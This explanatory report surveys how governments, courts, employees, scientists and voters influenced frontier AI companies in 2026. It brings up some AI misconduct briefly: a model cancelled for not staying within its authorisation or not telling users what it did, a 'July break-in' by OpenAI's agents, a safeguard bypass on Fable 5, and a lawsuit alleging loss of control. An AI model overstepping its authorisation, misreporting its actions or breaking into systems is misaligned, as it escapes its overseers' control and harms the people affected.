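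Enforcement of chip export controls is a weak point. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China.

### Export law applied to a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to an Amazon researcher who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

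Two weeks later the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future model releases, and report malicious activity. After talks with the government, OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

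This is the clearest case so far of a government changing what a frontier AI company did. One letter cut off customers worldwide from two leading models for nearly three weeks. It is less clear that this made anyone safer. Anthropic said the same weakness affected models that had been on the market for months, so attackers could have used those instead.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Lawyers at Mayer Brown write in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had advised companies since 2009 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. If the department's new reading is right, the department could presumably also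 stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad.

The government may have intervened more often than the public knows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" after scrutiny by the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. That would amount to an approval system that Congress never voted for. VandeHei doesn't name the models or give the reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether the decisions were sensible.

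### Laws for every developer

The European Union, China and some American states have chosen to write general rules.

| Law | Main duties | Who judges whether a model is safe enough to release | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The developer, but the European Commission can intervene | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
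| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Test services for the public and register them | The government | Depends on other laws, and officials can suspend a service |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | The developer | $3 million for a repeated violation |

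China's rules have changed products the most. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, once it had approval. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services. Under a technical standard from that year, companies should test a model with at least 2,000 questions. The model should decline at least 95% of the questions that officials want it to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hardly any customers want a chatbot that avoids Chinese politics, so companies probably would not have built one without the rules.

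The registration rules exist largely to control content. They don't cover systems a company keeps for its own use, and they haven't stopped Chinese developers from staying close to the frontier. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If China adopts such standards, they could also apply to training and internal use.

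The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, most of these companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so the Act's main effect on them may be that abandoning those promises could lead to fines.

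The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The delay would favor companies that had waited to spend money on compliance.

California's law took effect in January 2026. For a company earning $67 billion a year, as Anthropic was in the third quarter, the largest European fine would be about $2 billion. California's largest fine is $1 million, which such a company earns in eight minutes. California's law also lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so it would not have kept Anthropic to its earlier commitment to pause. But it requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks they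 find in their internal use of models, which a law about released products can easily miss.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states enforcing most of them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and California's law took effect three weeks later. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a larger Justice Department group has since absorbed the task force and will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits over AI.

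The companies also disagree about whether federal law should override state rules. In March 2025, Google asked for a federal law to replace state rules on frontier models, as Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reported. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). While Congress does nothing, a single large state can set a rule for the whole country, since a company has little reason to write separate safety frameworks for California and Texas.

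### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments are also customers and can refuse to buy. The US Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic that July. In September the department insisted that the model be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic said in a court filing, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

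On 4 March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation, ruling that it was invalid under the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority still thought Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates. The judges did not require malicious intent. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*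 (2026) notes that the government could therefore use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Unless the court intervenes, the designation it upheld remains in force. The California victory doesn't help contractors, because it concerned the other law.

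Anthropic has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The company still kept the two restrictions. It could afford to lose the contract itself, which was worth about 0.3% of its annual revenue by the autumn. A small supplier might have given in.

The Pentagon did not get what it wanted from Anthropic, but it had other suppliers. Within hours of the talks breaking down, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and said it contained similar limits. Replacing Claude was still inconvenient because, as Segal notes, it was supporting American operations in Iran when the department blacklisted it. The court's reasoning may have a more lasting effect than the lost sales, because any company thinking of restricting military use now knows what the government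 can do in return.

### A morally binding commitment

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. The document is two pages long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four things it asks of each company:

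1. Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and make sure they don't break into other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too.
4. Give an independent committee of the board the job of receiving the reports and making sure that the company fixes any problems.

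Trump called the voluntary AI safety accord he signed with six tech companies "morally binding". According to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), the accord sets no consequences for a company that breaks it. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that it lets companies define safety for themselves. Görgen writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that no public authority receives the auditors' reports.

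The accord therefore leaves the hardest decisions to company boards. They choose the auditor and decide how serious a finding is and whether it should delay a release. Some companies' committees can be much more independent than others. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace any director. OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to halt a release.

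Officials and the companies met on 3 December to agree on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date too. It is too early to see any effect. OpenAI cancelled a model's release over safety concerns the day before the signing, so companies sometimes hold back without an accord. Better evidence that the accord had an effect would be a company postponing a profitable release because its auditor objected.

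The promise may still gain some legal force, because American law forbids companies to mislead investors and customers about what they do. The accord also states that turning its steps into law may later make sense. On the day of the signing, Amodei said that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

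### A request to stop research

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted a small team, working closely with it, to do any further research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

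Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December after their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and would move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. They did not announce a pause, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) described this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing, while VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company paused.

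The government seems to have had more influence over publication than over research. The companies consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. But they might have kept their methods secret anyway, since researchers who find a serious flaw usually give people time to fix it.

Their argument against a pause has some support. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests, as with the telephone, that others with similar tools would find them too. But Chinese developers have less computing power and might take some months longer, unless they stole the results. Banks and governments need years to replace their encryption, so a few extra months would help them a little. A pause would not change the NSA's interest in that head start, and on 2 December the agency publicly urged everyone to start replacing old encryption immediately.

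No law clearly required the companies to comply with the request, but after the events of June and the Pentagon case, they had reason to think refusing might hurt them.

### Public money and public shares

Governments can also pay for the AI they want. The US government spends far too little on civilian AI research to influence frontier companies this way. Government funding matters more where private investment is scarce. India's government, for example, gave the start-up Sarvam AI access to about 4,000 Nvidia chips to train models in Indian languages. Sarvam would have struggled to pay for them itself.

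Some governments now want shares in AI companies and chipmakers. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun, through equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts. The United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It did not ask for a board seat, but it can buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up control of its factories, which gives Intel a reason to keep that control. India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of each large AI company.

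Kalash warns that a government that owns part of a company may be slower to investigate it or break it up. He would put the shares in a separate fund with little or no voting power. A 5% stake might change a government's incentives less than he fears, though. The government already gains when a profitable AI company does well, because the federal corporation tax takes 21 cents of each dollar of profit. A 5% shareholder would be entitled to about 4 cents of what is left. Owning half the company would change the government's incentives much more, especially if the shares carried votes.

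In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both kinds of ownership. He argues that in a market, many firms can try ideas and find out which ones work, and that a government with a stake would have to decide which firms, technical methods and uses deserved support. He would use general regulation to address the risks and broad taxes to address the distribution of wealth.

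That argument is strong where a failed experiment harms mainly the firm that tried it, but weaker where the failure would harm everyone, and a frontier of three companies is already far from the open competition he describes. In June the government decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, which supports his worry about officials choosing winners. But it held no shares in Anthropic, so a government can do this without ownership. Altman accepted the need for extensive safety tests but said he disliked the idea of the government picking customers.

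David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, makes a related objection to Amodei's proposals for mandatory tests and audits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he considers them "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs and small ones can't. California partly avoids this problem by imposing its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but this means that a smaller company with a dangerous model faces lighter rules.

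### Restraint and rivals

Trump's main argument against strict rules is that China would catch up. This is a serious objection to anything that slows American companies for long, but many rules take little time to follow. Reporting incidents takes hardly any, and guarding model weights against theft would help preserve the American lead.

The argument also assumes that the US should keep its whole lead over China, but Amodei wants to use up part of it. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called very substantial in so close a race. A law that imposed the same delay on all American AI companies would leave their order unchanged and use up six weeks of the lead. If the lead is three months, Congress could require such a delay once or twice without an agreement with Beijing, but not every year unless tighter chip controls or better security kept restoring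 the lead.

More state control could also make the race worse. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors argued against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. According to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025), they expected rivals to sabotage any country that tried to get far ahead, and thought this threat could deter everyone from trying. Experts at the research organisation RAND replied that cloud computing is too dispersed to disable easily, and that states had struggled to tell how advanced each other's nuclear programmes were. If they are right, a national project would be hard to deter, and other governments would have to guess how close it was to succeeding.

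## How much staff, scientists, voters and courts decide about AI

Employees, scientists, voters and people who sue cannot issue export rules or train a frontier model, but they can make some decisions harder for the governments and companies that do. Companies have often changed course soon after a protest or a lawsuit. The protest or lawsuit influenced them only if they would otherwise have changed later or not at all.

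| Who acted | What they did | What followed | What changed about the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | Protested against military work | Google let a contract lapse | Who built it |
| AI company staff, 2026 | Resigned and warned the public | Companies let in outside evaluators | Nothing clear so far |
| OpenAI's safety testers, 2026 | Failed a new model | OpenAI cancelled its release | Which version customers got |
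| Biologists, 1975 | Set rules for their own experiments | Funders enforced the rules | How researchers worked, and with which bacteria |
| Fields medallists, 2026 | Objected to how companies use famous problems | Companies carried on | Nothing |
| American voters, 2026 | Elected a new Congress | No new federal law yet | Nothing yet |
| Residents near data centres | Fought planning permission | Dozens of projects stopped or ran late | Where companies built, sometimes how |
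| Families of teenagers | Sued Character.AI | The company barred minors from open-ended chat | Who could use it, and some features |
| ChatGPT users, 2025 | Complained about losing a model | OpenAI restored it for six months | Which version customers could choose |

### Protest inside the companies

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it in spring 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of those principles.

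Google's executives had hoped the Maven work would grow, so the protest very probably changed their decision. The protest had much less effect on military AI. Palantir and other contractors took over the work, and Maven became a system that much of the American military uses. In 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons.

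The protests of 2026 were about the danger of the technology itself. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, resigned from Anthropic. In posts reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon's announcement on X drew more than 125 million views. He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up shares he would have received after six. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared that the pressure to win would lead to it.

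Amodei's call for slower development came four days later. Much of the push for a slowdown was already under way, so the call is hard to credit to Coxon alone. More than 1,200 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. By 19 August the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, was using the same phrase and asking whether the race had paused. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had discussed pacing for weeks. In his essay, Amodei gives two other reasons: AI's growing role in building AI and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

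The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that staff at several companies used Coxon's resignation to press executives for a pause. The resignation probably affected when Amodei spoke and how many people listened more than what he proposed. Altman also said that month that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, mainly because of safety concerns. The Israeli newspaper Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or only hastened the announcement of one that OpenAI had already planned.

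David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his departure in early October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes his argument that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. No particular decision at OpenAI can be traced to his leaving.

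### What the companies did next

On 16 November, two months after Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of the promise. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

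Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Evaluators depend on insiders who will talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the July incident, although talking to METR was his job. Outsiders can't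 tell which account is right, but even if OpenAI's is, the firings may lead other employees to say less to evaluators.

By early November, there was little sign that the warnings had slowed Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Later that month, Amodei announced the delay in training the next model. He said that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

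If those engineers stay in their new jobs, that could matter more than the delay. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original start date or the new one, and that Anthropic's products came out on time. Amodei attributed the delay to the need for better security and alignment. The protesting staff wanted this, but a cautious company might have made the same decision without them.

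Employees who test models can have a more direct effect. In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model didn't quite meet the bar for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. The testers changed which model people used, but only because executives accepted their findings, at a time when a scandal would have been especially damaging.

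Outside critics can also use a company's fear of losing staff. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes the anger over a federal bill, drafted in private by Anthropic, that would have made it very hard for officials to halt dangerous training. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the bill, but Wiblin says the new wording still would not let states stop a model's training or release, the power he cares about most.

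### Whether to stay or leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded researchers to resign in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He grants that insiders have more information and resources than the public, but he thinks safety work inside the companies sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model, and does not slow the AI race enough. He would like some of these researchers to join non-profits such as his own, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

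Dafoe made the opposite choice in 2021 and joined DeepMind. He was already advising its founders informally, but told 80,000 Hours that he could do more inside, where he would understand decisions better and reach more of the people making them. He also thinks it is worth helping careful, competent and wise leaders become more influential, and he counts DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg among them.

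Both men have a stake in the advice they give, since Bengio needs recruits and Dafoe works for Google. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that Anthropic's share sale made many of its employees millionaires, which gives them a financial reason to believe the case for staying.

Which advice is better depends a lot on the job. Dafoe's argument applies to people whom executives consult, and few employees are. Researchers who make models more capable usually aren't consulted, and when one leaves, the company slows down to the extent that the replacement is worse at the job. When a safety researcher leaves, safety work suffers in the same way, which is a reason to stay.

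Departures also change the mix of staff who remain. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would refuse to help with a reckless release. If 200 of them resign and nobody replaces them, the share who would refuse falls from 30% to 12.5% (100 of 800). The threat of a walkout brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. People who have already left can't make that threat, but it soon stops working if nobody ever carries it out.

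Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. An evaluator can speak more freely than an employee and still see some of what happens inside a company, but only as much as the company allows.

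All of these people have influence because companies need them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says AI is already speeding up its research. If AI eventually does most of that research, resignations will hurt companies much less.

### Scientists as rule-makers and as critics

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained on hold.

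In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded. The agreement changed what scientists made as well as where they worked. For example, the biologist Roy Curtiss bred a strain of *E. coli* that could hardly live outside a laboratory. Officials relaxed the rules from the late 1970s because no harm had appeared. The absence of harm may mean that the precautions worked or that the experiments were never very dangerous.

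Conditions at Asilomar were unusually favourable because the participants did the experiments themselves, one public funder paid for many of them, and hardly any industry stood to lose money by waiting. The participants left out biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly used genetic engineering in its weapons programme. Not everyone accepted that scientists should settle the matter. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of residents approved them with extra safeguards.

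Mathematicians had much less power over AI companies. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies damage mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because the real goal is understanding and solving a problem is only a stand-in for it.

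The companies carried on. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in a language that computers can check. OpenAI announced another major result four days later. A 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, which is easier to understand, followed within a week, but there is no evidence that the declaration prompted it.

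The medallists could not withhold anything the companies needed. Climate scientists maintained their taboo on geoengineering for decades largely because they would have done the research themselves. AI companies, by contrast, don't need mathematicians' permission or grants from mathematical institutes, and they get excellent publicity when their systems solve a problem.

Scientists who ask governments to act also depend on how those governments respond. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI with hacking skills and keep a register of serious incidents. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, replied that the AI Act was already sufficient.

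### Voters and neighbours

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation put money into the November 2026 US elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

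Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's money evidently did not buy it a friendly Congress. The results are weaker evidence that voters chose candidates for their views on AI, because a group can do well by backing likely winners.

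The new Congress takes office in January 2027. Trump can veto its bills, though two-thirds of both houses can override him. The law firm WilmerHale observed in November that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills, which many voters blame on data centres. The new Congress's first AI laws may address these issues rather than the dangers that worry Coxon and Bengio.

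People who live near a proposed data centre have had quicker results, because a town or county can often refuse permission. By March 2025, opponents had blocked six American projects and delayed ten, according to Data Center Watch, which is run by the security company 10a Labs. It counted 20 more blocked or delayed in the next three months, and about 75 in the first quarter of 2026.

These counts combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, and a developer can try again nearby. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents protested about its use of water and electricity. The developers continued on the same site, outside the city limits, but the opposition led them to change the design to cool the computers with much less water.

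Local opposition would have to stop a lot of construction to slow AI much. Suppose total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and opponents permanently block a tenth of the capacity that companies planned to add. By the end of the year the total is 2.35 times its starting level instead of 2.5, which puts the industry about 25 days behind. If companies move the blocked projects to other sites, the delay is shorter.

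### Families in court

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families later sued over harm to their children, including the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

Character.AI announced new safety measures as soon as Garcia's suit became public. That December it introduced a separate model for teenagers, with tighter limits on romantic and sexual replies. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. By late November 2025 the company had barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with several families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and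 hired its founders.

The lawsuits probably caused the first changes, which came within weeks. The ban had several likely causes. By the time the company announced it, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating companion chatbots, California had passed a law on them, and two senators had just proposed barring minors from using them. But the families' lawsuits had helped draw that attention, so they may have contributed to the ban too.

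Character.AI announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will continue but that it will not transfer minors' accounts or data. Because the families settled, no court decided whether the company was liable, so other developers have no ruling to follow.

The threat of damages can still change AI companies' products. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. OpenAI promised parental controls a week later and introduced them in September.

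Lawsuits work best when an identifiable person has already suffered harm, and they are poorly suited to a disaster that hasn't happened. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to use one more broadly when he sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The suit came in the same week as OpenAI's agreements with evaluators, but it probably didn't cause them, because such agreements take longer than a few days to negotiate.

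### Who can reach the people who decide

For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues asked 12 decision-makers how they influence their institutions and how others influence them. The participants worked in universities, government, business and civil society in North America and Europe. Each received a questionnaire adapted to their job, with five-point ratings and open questions. It covered 13 "levers", such as regulators, social norms, conferences and personal contacts. The researchers then compared the answers with each participant's published work and presented the participants as fictional characters with real quotations. They promised 12 such portraits but printed ten.

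Most participants felt able to make major changes in their own institutions, particularly during a crisis. A rabbi described moving centuries-old services online within days when the pandemic began. Nearly all said that people affected by their decisions could contact them, but few dealt regularly with outside interest groups. One civil servant claimed to be open to the public but refused to answer most of the questions for security reasons. A senator relied heavily on interest groups and tested them by asking who disagreed with them and why.

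Mackenzie and colleagues hypothesize that informal influence is gaining on formal procedures but remains confined to small, separate elites, and they leave this for others to test. Twelve people's accounts of their own power can't establish it, and nobody checked whether the decisions they described would have gone differently without them. If the hypothesis is right, groups without personal access to politicians are at a disadvantage.

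### A billion users

Users are the largest such group. OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, yet no organisation bargains with it on their behalf. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups seldom organise when each member has only a small stake. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $5 a year to every ChatGPT user. Together they would gain $6 billion a year, but each user's time for an evening of campaigning would probably be worth more than $5, and users who did nothing would benefit just as much if the rule passed. A company that stood to lose $1 billion from the rule would have good reason to pay lobbyists to oppose it.

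Most users pay nothing, never meet each other and can switch to a competitor in minutes. Switching can put pressure on a company when many people do it at once. After OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks in early 2026, a boycott campaign spread and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Within days, OpenAI added wording to the contract against domestic surveillance of Americans. Some OpenAI employees had also objected, so the change can't be attributed to users alone.

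Users have also won back a product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within about a day. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but the company did not reverse its decision.

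People who use AI at work each have much more at stake, and they can sometimes organise through a union. The Writers Guild of America went on strike against Hollywood studios for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, or pay a writer less by treating AI-generated text as source material. The writers gained control over how studios use language models in their work, but had no say in how AI companies build the models.
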